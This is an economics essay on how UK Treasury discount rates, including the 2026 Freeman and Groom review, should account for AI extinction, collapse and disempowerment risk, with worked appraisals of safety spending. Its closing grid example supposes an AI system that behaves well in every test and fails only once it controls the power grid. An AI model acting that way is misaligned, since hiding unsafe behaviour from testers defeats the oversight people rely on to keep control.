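In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman used the formula's behaviour at extreme losses to challenge cost-benefit analysis itself. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, so people have to estimate the spread from limited evidence. Allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve suggests. Each halving of consumption multiplies the value of a pound by the same factor, 2.4 if μ is 1.25. The probability of such a loss also shrinks with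 each halving, but by a smaller and smaller proportion. Eventually the value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of a guaranteed future pound is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a floor on consumption below which people die, basing the floor on what people pay to reduce their risk of death. With μ at 2 and a life valued at 100 years of consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption, and a pound there is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is now. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of falling to the floor would lower the discount rate by 1 point, enough to cancel the effect of a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of extinction. If civilisation is worth ten times the value used for a life, the floor drops to 0.1 percent and the effect is about a hundred times larger. He accepted that the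 analysis then depends on a number "about whose size we are highly unsure".

Weitzman's method is also difficult to use for a discount rate because it gives a pound the same enormous value below the floor as at the floor. That may be a reasonable way to express how much people would pay to avoid extinction, but it cannot apply to the benefits of a bridge after everyone has died.

Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only when extreme outcomes are unusually likely and people are strongly averse to risk. Weitzman needs less risk aversion than that, only that μ stays above some positive number however poor people become. The first condition matters more. On the curve in Freeman and Groom's review, the value of a pound is finite as long as μ is smaller than the curve's exponent, which they estimate at between 10.7 and 16.5, far above any plausible μ. But this result depends on the choice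 of curve, and five British falls averaging 10 percent can't show which curve is right for a fall of 90 percent.

Weitzman also anticipated the objection that the infinity is only a mathematical accident. He argued that capping the losses removes it, but that the answer then depends on the cap. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The basic idea holds for AI. When the worst survivable outcomes are both very bad and hard to rule out, an official who blends them into a discount rate will get a number that mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of cap.

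### Sorting the outcomes of AI

The forecasts of AI catastrophe cover outcomes that should move the rate in different directions.

| Outcome | Value of a saved pound afterwards | Effect on the discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | Rises by the yearly chance |
| Lasting collapse | Much higher, for good | Falls, and by a lot if the loss is deep |
| Recoverable disaster | Higher for a few years | Falls very slightly |

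Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction, so it belongs in the first row. The expert study that counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe is at the other end. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a loss of $100 billion is about 0.1 percent of that and has a negligible effect on the rate.

How long a disaster lasts matters as much as how deep it is. With μ at 1.25, a 1 percent yearly chance of a permanent 30 percent loss of consumption raises the value of a guaranteed benefit in year 30 by 18 percent, because a disaster in any of the 30 years would leave people poorer when the benefit arrives. If consumption recovers after one year, only a disaster in year 30 matters, and the value rises by 0.6 percent. Freeman and Groom found the same pattern in simulations with a 2 percent yearly chance of a 40 percent fall in consumption. The risk lowered the discount rate, an even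 chance of recovering most of the loss the next year raised it, and adding a one-in-five chance of a second collapse lowered it again.

It is harder to say how the prospect of permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but no longer control their future, would affect interest rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats it like extinction, arguing that investors who expected AI to turn out very badly would push rates up by rushing to spend their wealth before they died or lost power. This is right about disempowerment if whoever takes control also takes people's savings, since saving is then as futile as it is before extinction. If people keep their savings but become poorer, they have a reason to save more, and rates should fall.

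In some AI scenarios, the discount rate would also rise over time, whereas the Treasury's rate falls. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an AI-run economy in which the risk of extinction grows with consumption, so extinction is eventually certain and faster growth brings it sooner. Both the extinction risk and the wealth effect would then push the rate up.

Even if people agree on the probability of a catastrophe, it is therefore uncertain whether the risk should raise or lower the discount rate. The 2026 expert panel's rapid-progress forecast of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity came to about 0.14 percent a year. If every such event were an extinction, the discount rate should rise by 0.14 percentage points. If every one permanently halved the survivors' consumption, the rate should fall by 0.19 points, and if they permanently lost 90 percent, it should fall by 2.3 points.

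An official can avoid choosing a sign by valuing the project separately in each outcome. Take the railway again, with benefits of £100 million in year 30, and split the 10 percent AI risk into a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 5 percent chance of a lasting collapse that halves both consumption and the railway's benefits. At the Green Book's μ of 1, each pound counts double after the collapse:

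0.90 × £100 million + 0.05 × £50 million × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = £95 million

At 3.5 percent this is worth £33.8 million today, compared with £32.1 million if the official treats the whole 10 percent as extinction. By the same calculation, an emergency food store that still delivered £100 million of benefits after the collapse would be worth £100 million before discounting, so the two AI risks together would not reduce its value.

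## How have published valuations of AI catastrophe handled the discount rate?

Most published valuations of preventing an AI catastrophe enter the risk from AI as a separate probability and use a discount rate that includes little or no catastrophe risk. They therefore avoid most of the double counting that the Green Book's catastrophe allowance, L, can cause. A British official who used one of these methods with the Treasury's rate of 1.5 or 3.5 percent would reintroduce the double counting. The size of the error would depend largely on whether the valuation counts future generations or only people alive now.

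### What their discount rates contain

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separate natural from man-made risk most carefully. They model a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety as technology advances. The planner discounts future wellbeing at 2 percent a year, which can represent impatience, "natural and unavoidable existential risk", or both. They model man-made risk separately because the planner can change it. They cite an estimate that the chance of natural events ending humanity is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so nearly all of the 2 percent must be impatience.

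Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, discounts at 1 percent a year and treats AI as a one-off chance of extinction. He notes that other existential risks could enter through the discount factor, but he leaves them out and expects them to matter little if they are small. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, examines how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. He uses an effective discount rate of 2 percent, the sum of 1 percent for time preference (net of births) and a 1 percent death rate.

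Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses two discount rates from US regulatory practice, 3 and 7 percent. Officially, these rates reflect impatience and the return the money could earn elsewhere, so they include no allowance for catastrophe.

Growiec and Prettner build extinction into the discount rate. If births balance deaths, their rate equals M, the yearly chance of extinction.

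| Valuation | Yearly discount rate | Where the AI risk enters |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 2% | A separate hazard that policy can change |
| Jones, on spending | 1% | A one-off chance of extinction after ten years |
| Jones, on growth | 2% | A one-off chance of extinction when people adopt the AI |
| Shulman and Thornley | 3% and 7% | A cut in the chance of catastrophe within a decade |
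| Growiec and Prettner | M, if births equal deaths | Inside the discount rate |

An official who uses Growiec and Prettner's method should not add L, because M already covers extinction from every cause. Total future wellbeing in their model is finite only if (1 − M) × (1 + n) is below 1, where n is population growth. With M at the Treasury's 1 percent, the total stays finite if the population grows by up to 1 percent a year. With M at Stern's 0.1 percent, any growth above 0.1 percent a year makes the future infinitely valuable, so preventing extinction would be worth any price unless the official also discounts for impatience.

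### How much to spend on prevention

Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

In the model, AI may kill everyone at the end of a ten-year period. With no spending on safety the chance is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. A full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. People care only about their own lives, and μ is 2. With these figures, the best share of income to spend each year, s, solves

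2^(10s) = 0.0347 × V × (1 − s)²

V is the present value of a person's life after the danger, measured in years of average consumption. The left side rises with s because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side falls because people miss each further dollar of consumption more. The 0.0347 combines the half a percentage point of risk that spending can remove with how effective the spending is.

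The remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth about 180 years of consumption. After ten years, a quarter of that life has passed, so the rest is worth 135 years of consumption. Discounting that over ten years at 1 percent a year reduces it to 122. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade.

The formula can also include the risks that Jones left out. A background risk of 1 percent a year during the ten years of danger lowers V to 110 and spending to 14.8 percent. If the same risk continues through the 30 years of life that follow, V is about 95 and spending is 13.2 percent. If the background risk is instead Stern's 0.1 percent a year throughout, spending is 15.6 percent.

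Correcting an overlap would change the best share even less. A 1 percent risk over ten years is about 0.1 percent a year. If Jones's 1 percent discount already included that hazard, removing it would raise the best share from 15.8 to 15.9 percent.

Other assumptions matter far more. Halving either the AI risk or the value of life cuts the best share to 8.3 percent of GDP, and assuming that spending could remove only a fifth of the risk cuts it to 5.9 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including an AI risk between zero and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent. In a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending ineffective.

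The discount rate has little effect here because the danger is only ten years away and only people already alive are counted. It matters much more when future generations are included. Jones adds them by assuming one further population as large as today's, with each newborn's life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the best share to 29.5 percent. But he chooses the size of that future population directly, so the calculation doesn't explicitly include the chance that something else ends society first.

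A British official could use the health discount rate to value future life. In Jones's figures, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of average consumption. Multiplying 4.5 by the present value of life after year 10, calculated earlier for four sizes of L, gives a new V for the formula.

| Catastrophe allowance in the health rate | Years of life after year 10, present value | Best spending, share of GDP |
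|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 57.4 | 23.8% |
| 0.5% | 90.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.1% | 157.0 | 34.1% |
| None | 190.2 | 36.0% |

If half of L were AI risk, removing the overlap would raise the best share of national income to spend on AI safety by nearly 5 percentage points. Replacing L with Stern's figure would raise it by 10 points. No government will spend a quarter of national income on AI safety, and the model is too simple to justify it, but the comparison between rows depends only on how L affects the value of the future.

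Shulman and Thornley want a case for prevention that does not depend on distant generations. They estimate that a package of measures for the United States, including vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. AI safety and governance might take $10 billion of that. They assume that the package cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, this would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.

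At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley count the whole benefit at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 percent, which leaves $646 billion. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

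Adding a 1 percent catastrophe allowance to the 7 percent rate would lower the $646 billion to about $588 billion, still well above the cost. The cost would exceed the benefits only if the rate rose above 12 percent. The package also does not depend on a precise estimate of its effect. It breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points at a 7 percent rate, or by 0.068 points at 8 percent.

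A stricter test in the same chapter values each year of healthy life at $100,000. The package is then worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs, and adding one percentage point to the discount rate would reduce this to about $375 billion, so the package would fail. This result depends on the 7 percent rate and on counting all of the roughly 44 years each survivor has left at full value. If the official instead discounts those years and the ten before them at the Green Book's health rate, the package is worth about $510 billion, or $690 billion if the official leaves out L, and it passes either way.

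### How much risk to accept

AI could also make people much richer, so preventing risk is only one side of the decision. In the simpler of the two models in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, a society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones shows that the society should stop using the AI when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

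How long people should run the AI depends on μ, the elasticity of marginal utility. If μ is 1, as in the Green Book, they should run it for 40 years, making themselves 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If μ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio of growth to risk is five, and they should never start.

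The discount rate cancels out of Jones's model, so counting catastrophe risk in both the rate and the model cannot affect the result. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Extinction would destroy the same future years that growth would improve, so a higher discount rate shrinks the loss and the gain by the same proportion.

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth of 2 percent a year without AI, and the discount rate no longer cancels. The question becomes how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept to get the AI. In the most extreme case, AI makes consumption infinite straight away. With μ at 2, even that is worth only a limited amount, because wellbeing has an upper bound. If r is the effective discount rate, the largest acceptable risk is

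1/(1 + 6) × 1/(1 + 2%/r)

where 6 is the present value of a year of life in years of consumption. At Jones's r of 2 percent this gives 7.1 percent. The table adds a background risk to r. Its last column covers an AI that also halves the ordinary death rate, for which Jones has a longer formula.

| Background risk added | Acceptable risk, infinite consumption | The same, with the death rate halved |
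|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0.1% a year | 7.3% | 29.4% |
| 1.0% a year | 8.6% | 23.8% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Without AI, people would still grow richer, but slowly. A high background risk makes those later gains less likely to arrive, which favours taking the gamble now. But longer lives pay off mainly in the distant future, so the same background risk makes them less attractive. In an extreme case, Jones lowers the discount rate to almost zero in the world with AI, and people should then accept a risk of about 90 percent to halve the death rate. An official who counted a 1 percent risk twice could therefore be too reckless or too cautious, depending on what the AI is expected to do.

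A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, modifies Jones's model so that growth and risk unfold over time instead of all at once. It evaluates a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when μ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. A discount rate that wrongly included AI's own risk would make such a pause look less worthwhile, because it would give less weight to the safer years that follow.

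### When spending on safety changes the hazard

Society faces the risk once in Jones's model, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from technology that people keep using, so the hazard lasts and the planner keeps adjusting to it. In their illustration, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard. Halving the share of potential income that people consume, and spending the rest on safety, cuts the hazard to a quarter.

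Early on, the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and extra consumption matters more. The hazard rises as technology advances. Once people are richer, an extra pound of consumption does less good and the future is worth more, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about pollution. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year to match Stern's figure and start the decline about 25 years from now. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65 percent chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe.

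Their main conclusion is that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk, because it shortens the dangerous period. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The conclusion holds at any discount rate, so correcting for double counting would not reverse it.

The discount rate affects how safe the planner chooses to be. With their values, the hazard at any advanced level of technology is eventually proportional to the discount rate raised to the power 0.8. Adding the Treasury's 1 percent to their 2 percent would therefore raise the long-run hazard by 38 percent, because the planner would value the future less. If their 2 percent already included today's man-made hazard of 0.1 percent, taking it out would lower the long-run hazard by about 4 percent. Double counting in this model misstates the value of safety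 and also leads the planner to buy less of it, which raises the hazard.

In this model, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if μ is greater than 1, because otherwise the hazard falls too slowly. At the Green Book's μ of exactly 1, even the best plan eventually ends in certain catastrophe, while Freeman and Groom's recommended 1.25 leaves some chance of survival. A small change in μ therefore matters more for long-run survival than any change in the discount rate. The result matters little for a 60-year appraisal, however, because it concerns the infinite future and depends on the particular shape of the hazard.

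In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner challenge the common assumption in this literature that stopping technological development would be perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. An appraisal of a halt to AI development therefore needs a separate hazard rate for the future without AI.

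### What British officials have done

Official British work on AI regulation has described some of the harms that regulation would prevent without putting a monetary value on them. The government's *UK AI Regulation Impact Assessment* of 2023 compared four options, from weakest to strongest: doing nothing, letting existing regulators follow voluntary principles, giving those regulators a duty to consider the principles with support from central government, and creating a single AI regulator with new legal requirements. The assessment separated the costs and benefits that officials could express in money from those they could not, and it divided the costs between government and business.

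A supporting study, the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, covered the cost of regulation to government and firms, and how consumer trust and market uncertainty affect purchases and investment. It discussed preventing harms such as social manipulation and discrimination, but without giving figures. Its first conclusion was that any ban should target harmful outcomes carefully, to avoid removing low-risk products from the market.

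A harm described only in words has no present value, so discounting cannot reduce it and L cannot lead to double counting. But the harm also adds nothing to the total, while the cost of complying with the rules is counted in full. For a policy whose main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, this leaves out much more than double counting through the discount rate would.

Officials could avoid estimating a policy's benefit by calculating how much risk it would have to remove to cover its cost. Suppose a scheme to test AI models costs £100 million today, the country has 70 million people, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. If AI killed everyone in Britain in ten years' time, the loss would be £140 trillion, or about £121 trillion at the 1.5 percent health rate. The scheme's benefit would cover its cost if it cut the chance of that event by one in 1.2 million. With L left out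 of the rate, the threshold would be one in 1.3 million. Few people could say whether a testing scheme meets one of these thresholds but not the other, so the double counting would hardly matter to the decision.

The argument that the Green Book overlaps with AI risk has to be assembled from the parts of its discount rate. The Effective Altruism Forum post includes two of these pieces in footnotes. It gives the UK's 3.5 percent rate in one, and explains in another that a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI has the same effect as discounting at 1 percent. The post does not connect them or mention that the 3.5 percent already includes L.

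## Does the 3 percent rate adopted in 2026 still overlap with AI risk?

Freeman and Groom's June 2026 review kept the 1 percentage point of L in the discount rate but changed it from an allowance for catastrophe to a systematic risk premium, which is added for projects whose benefits rise and fall with national income. The premium does not measure the chance that society will still exist in year 30, so an official could add an estimate of AI extinction risk without counting it twice. But the review also proposed a lower rate for projects that protect society in bad times, which could create a new overlap for AI disasters that leave survivors.

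### How the review reached 3 percent

Freeman and Groom took L out of the old formula and put in R, a new term for rare disasters that people survive:

r = δ + μg + R = 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They did not recommend 1.875 percent because the formula simplifies a great deal and its inputs are hard to estimate. They compared it with after-inflation yields on British government bonds, which in June 2026 ran from 1.7 percent at 10 years to 2.2 percent at 20 and 30 years. Their survey and other governments' guidance also pointed to about 2 percent, so they chose that rate for risk-free benefits. Hayden Holmes, a health economist at York Health Economics Consortium, contrasts the new 3 percent rate with a five-year government bond yield of around 5 percent. That yield includes inflation and the Green Book rate does not, so the gap is much smaller than it looks.

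The risk premium is added to a base rate of 2 percent. Under the Arrow–Lind theorem, a government can ignore the risk of its projects because it spreads that risk over so many taxpayers. Freeman and Groom reject this for risks that track the whole economy, since a recession hits taxpayers all at once. The standard model of such risks gives a very small premium. Allowing for rare disasters raises it to between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, and they think 0.5 percent is defensible on welfare grounds. Survey answers were closer to 1 percent, other countries use anything from 0 to 2 percent, and financial markets imply about 1.9 percent for an average public project. They settled on 1 percent, for a total of 3 percent.

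Welfare economics alone would have given a rate of 2.375 percent for an average project (1.875 plus 0.5). This equals δ + μg because the reduction for rare disasters and the premium cancel out. The other 0.625 percentage points of the 3 percent rate come from markets, surveys and foreign practice.

### What the Treasury decided

The terms of reference gave Freeman and Groom full control over their report and left the Treasury free to accept or reject their recommendations. On 4 September 2026 the Treasury said it would lower the rate to encourage investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The Budget of 28 October confirmed the cut, and by the University of York's count ministers accepted 20 of the review's 23 recommendations in full or in part.

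The Treasury published a 19-page response on Budget day (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026) and revised its guidance. The notice on HM Treasury's web page *The Green Book* (2013), which has carried each edition since that year, describes the revision only as "changes to the approach to discounting".

Neither the count of accepted recommendations nor the headline rate settles what L now means, because two different sums give 3 percent:

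Freeman and Groom's: 2.0% risk-free + 1.0% risk premium = 3.0%

The old formula with slower growth: 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 1.5%) = 3.0%

In the second sum, L is still the allowance for catastrophe. The first sum is the likelier basis for the new rate, because York Health Economics Consortium says the Treasury accepted the review's recommendation, which defines the 3 percent as a risk-free rate plus an adjustment for systematic risk. An official should check how the October 2026 guidance defines L before adding an AI estimate to the appraisal. Officials should also check whether the guidance adopts the review's proposals on health and on social insurance, since ministers could have changed or rejected those while accepting the 3 percent rate.

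### Extinction under the new rate

In the railway example, £100 million of benefits arrive in year 30, and there is a 10 percent chance that AI ends society first. At 3 percent the benefits are worth £41.2 million, and multiplying by 0.9 for the AI risk gives £37.1 million. If L is a risk premium, £37.1 million is correct and nothing needs to be removed from the rate. If L is still a catastrophe allowance and already contains the whole AI hazard, the correct value is £41.1 million.

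At 3 percent, even with the AI risk counted in full, the railway is worth more than the £35.6 million it was worth at 3.5 percent with no separate AI risk, because the cut in the rate more than offsets a one-in-ten chance of extinction over 30 years.

Freeman and Groom's design has no term for the end of society from any cause, since R covers only disasters that people survive. An official who adds AI extinction and nothing else therefore treats pandemics and nuclear war as if they could not end society. Adding Stern's 0.1 percent a year for those other dangers reduces the railway's £37.1 million to £36.0 million. The omission is small, but it is the opposite of the problem with the old rate, which probably included too much catastrophe risk.

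The 3 percent rate could still include a little extinction risk through bond yields. Investors who feared extinction would demand a higher return on every asset, so the 2 percent yield that Freeman and Groom used as a check could partly reflect that fear. But the comparison with other evidence raised their risk-free rate by only 0.125 percentage points. If AI extinction risk accounted for all of that increase, counting it again would undervalue a benefit in year 30 by less than 4 percent. The market evidence for the risk premium is less affected because it depends on the gap between the returns on shares and on safe bonds. Extinction would make both worthless, so fear of it would raise both returns and leave the gap roughly unchanged.

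### A lower rate for social insurance projects

Freeman and Groom would allow two exceptions to the 3 percent rate, both only with the Treasury's consent. The first is for a project with good evidence that its risk differs from the average. The second is for what they call social insurance projects, which reduce severe risks to the whole of society and bring their highest returns when the economy is in steep decline. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures to prevent the largest terrorist attacks. These projects would get a premium of −0.5 percent instead of +1 percent, which would lower their rate to 1.5 percent.

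| Rate | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | £1 million in year 30 | £1 million in year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, February 2026 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £356,300 | £197,300 |
| Standard, as the review proposed | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £412,000 | £251,400 |
| Social insurance, as the review proposed | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £639,800 | £524,300 |

The reasoning is the same as for home insurance, which households buy for more than their expected loss because it pays out when the house has burned down. Freeman and Groom argue that even a low chance of similarly bad outcomes has a large effect on social value, so the ordinary rate can substantially undervalue a project whose benefits come when they happen.

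### Would AI safety spending qualify?

Some preparation for AI disasters that people survive would qualify fairly easily. Manual backups for the power grid, or a team that can restore payments after an AI-run cyberattack, would be useful mainly in a disaster, like the vaccine stocks and disease controls of a pandemic programme.

Prevention is a less obvious case, because nobody becomes poorer if a testing scheme stops a disaster. Freeman and Groom's counter-terrorism example suggests that prevention counts too, since it concerns averting attacks. The economics supports this, but with a smaller weight than for helping people after a loss. At their μ of 1.25, a pound given to people who have already lost half their consumption does 2.38 times as much good as a pound today. Preventing the loss does about 1.51 times as much good per pound saved, because the first pounds lost would have come from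 people who were still well off.

The main difficulty is that an AI disaster may follow an AI boom. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Rapid progress would probably also make people richer until the disaster. Suppose AI doubles consumption and a catastrophe then halves it, leaving people where they would have been without AI. Each pound of loss that a safety policy prevents is then worth only about 0.64 of an ordinary pound. Because the policy's benefits arrive when people are unusually rich, it is not insurance in Freeman and Groom's sense, and it should have a higher discount rate rather than a lower one.

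An official arguing for 1.5 percent would therefore have to show either that the danger comes mostly in scenarios where the economy is already weak, or that the collapse would leave people well below today's living standards. The second seems easier to defend, because a disaster severe enough to destroy industry would leave people poor however fast the economy had grown beforehand.

Preventing extinction fits the first half of the definition because it would mitigate the most severe risk there is. It does not fit the second half, because extinction would leave no survivors in a poor world to find a pound especially useful. The benefits are the lives people go on to live, in both ordinary and prosperous years, so they do not justify a negative premium. If an AI policy reduces both the risk of extinction and the risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors poorer, a single rate will be wrong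 for at least one of them.

### Counting the survivors' poverty twice

An official who allows for the same risk in both the benefits and the discount rate counts it twice. The social insurance rate makes this possible for disasters that people survive. For example, an emergency food store might deliver £100 million of food in year 30, but only if an AI disaster has halved consumption. If the chance of that is 5 percent, the expected benefit is £5 million before any adjustment.

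| Method | Weight on a survivor's pound | Rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rate | 1 | 3.0% | £2.1 million |
| Social insurance rate | 1 | 1.5% | £3.2 million |
| Weight the benefits | 2.38 | 2.375% | £5.9 million |
| Weight the benefits and use the low rate | 2.38 | 1.5% | £7.6 million |

The third row is the consistent calculation. It uses a rate of 2.375 percent, which is δ + μg with no adjustment for disasters, because the weight already contains that adjustment. The last row overstates the store's value by 29 percent. Combining the weight with the 2 percent risk-free rate would still overstate it by 12 percent, because R already lowers that rate to allow for disasters. The error is much smaller for a railway that loses benefits along with everyone else, because the disaster term and the premium roughly cancel.

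The low rate alone understates the store's value by nearly half. The effect of a lower discount rate grows with time, but a survivor's poverty depends on the disaster. If the disaster came in year 5, moving from 3 to 1.5 percent would raise the store's value by only 8 percent, while a pound would still be worth 138 percent more to a survivor than it is today. The 1.5 percent rate alone gives the right value if consumption falls by about 19 percent in year 30, or by about 3 percent in year 5. Several of the forecasts of AI catastrophe concern the next five or ten years, when the lower rate would make the least difference.

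### Lives saved

The old guidance discounts health at 1.5 percent. Freeman and Groom would abolish that separate rate and have officials convert health into pounds for each year, let the value of health rise as people get richer, and discount the result like anything else. They suggest growth of about 2 percent a year as an acceptable default until there is better evidence, and say that the change of method would then make no material difference. That is true at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, but not at 3 percent. A health benefit worth £1 million at today's values and arriving in year 30 would be worth £639,800 under the old guidance and about £746,000 under the new method at 3 percent. If health values grew at 1.5 percent, in line with the review's own forecast of consumption, the new figure would be £644,000, close to the old one.

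The choice matters more for preventing extinction, because most of the lives it would save are far in the future. The table shows how much a life saved in a later year counts compared with one saved now.

| Method | Year 30 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Health rate, February 2026 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Proposed standard rate, health values growing 1.5% a year | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Proposed standard rate, health values growing 2% a year | 0.75 | 0.56 |
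| Proposed social insurance rate, health values growing 2% a year | 1.16 | 2.46 |

In the last row, a life saved in a century counts for about two and a half times as much as a life saved today. This can't be what anyone intends. It results from combining two of the review's proposals for a project such as pandemic preparedness, whose benefits are mostly lives. The social insurance rate assumes that the benefits come when people are poor, while the 2 percent growth in health values assumes that people keep getting richer. Officials would have to slow that growth or stop using the low rate for lives. Otherwise an AI safety policy classed as social insurance would gain a very large and unjustified advantage over one that was not.

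Removing the separate health rate also leaves an older objection unanswered. Holmes observes that people can't trade or save health as they can money, and that many would accept somewhat worse health now in return for better health later. If so, converting health into pounds and discounting the pounds imposes a preference that people may not have. The Treasury's revision may not change decisions about medicines, because NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments to fund, chooses its own discount rate. Holmes says the basis for that rate is unclear.

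### When a discount rate is the wrong tool

Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis instead of a standard schedule of discount rates for any project with effects beyond 125 years and for transformational projects, which may change the economy's growth rate. In this analysis, officials add up people's wellbeing with and without the project in each future they think possible.

An AI policy shows how this works. In Jones's figures, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of average consumption. At a μ of 1.25, a year lived on half of today's consumption is worse than an ordinary year by 0.76 years of consumption. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of extinction at the end of year 10 by one percentage point, and does the same for the chance of a permanent halving of consumption. In every later year, each person gains on average

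0.01 × 4.5 + 0.01 × 0.76 = 0.053 years of consumption

The policy's total benefit is worth about 8.3 years of consumption per person, ignoring growth and discounting at 0.5 percent for impatience plus Stern's 0.1 percent for other extinction risks. Extinction accounts for 86 percent of that total. The official does not have to decide whether the policy is a social insurance project, because the calculation already includes how badly off people would be in each future. It does require a figure for the background risk, which the new rate no longer supplies. With the old 1 percent allowance instead of Stern's 0.1 percent, the same policy would be worth 3.0 years.

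It is uncertain whether an AI policy would get this treatment. Under the review, effort should be proportionate to a project's scale, cost, complexity and risk. A £100 million testing scheme is small by cost but possibly the largest project in government by risk. An official who judged it by its budget would use 3 percent and a 10-year horizon, which would leave out nearly all of the benefit.

Others who responded to the review had similar worries about large changes. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, an August 2026 post from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, asks whether tools designed for incremental decisions are good enough for projects meant to bring fundamental change. It lists technological innovation among the forces that could reshape society for decades. Before the review reported, the climate economists at CETEx argued in their *Response to the UK Government review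 of discounting in the Green Book* that discounting matters most for transformational projects, such as climate policy. They recommended that the Treasury continue to base the rate on society's preferences.

Freeman and Groom agreed with CETEx about the basis of the rate but disagreed with its proposal to remove impatience. They also recommended that the Treasury stop requiring a second calculation without δ for very long projects. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could see who gains and when. For an AI policy, this may be more informative than a second total because it would show how many of the lives saved belong to people not yet born. But the review would rule out all sensitivity tests on the rate, so an official unsure about catastrophe could no longer show the result with and without L and would have to include that uncertainty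 in the estimate of AI risk.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

The review also recommends real options analysis for irreversible outcomes "such as extinction or lock-in". The method puts a value on being able to wait for better information before making an irreversible choice. This advice is in the review's remarks on the environment, where extinction probably means the loss of a species, but the method applies just as well to AI.

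Suppose a government is deciding whether to let AI systems run part of the power grid. There is a 60 percent chance that the systems are safe, in which case the gain is £10 billion. If they are unsafe, the loss is £8 billion, and the engineers who could have taken back control will have left.

Approve now: 0.6 × £10 billion − 0.4 × £8 billion = £2.8 billion

Test for a year, then approve only if safe: 0.6 × £10 billion ÷ 1.03 = £5.8 billion

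An appraisal that compared approval now only with no approval at all would pass the project and miss the better choice, which is to wait for the tests. If the tests never rejected a safe system, waiting would be better as long as they caught more than about 2.6 percent of the dangerous ones. At the old 3.5 percent rate the threshold would be about 3.1 percent, so the discount rate hardly affects the answer.

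The argument for waiting assumes that delay causes no irreversible loss of its own and that the danger can be detected before approval. The first assumption could fail if a rival's less careful system took over in the meantime. The second would fail if a system behaved well in every test and failed only once it controlled the grid, in which case the year's wait would be worthless and would cost about £80 million in delayed benefits. Where both assumptions hold, the official can put the AI risk entirely into the probabilities of each outcome and use the discount rate only for the passage of time, which avoids the overlap with L.
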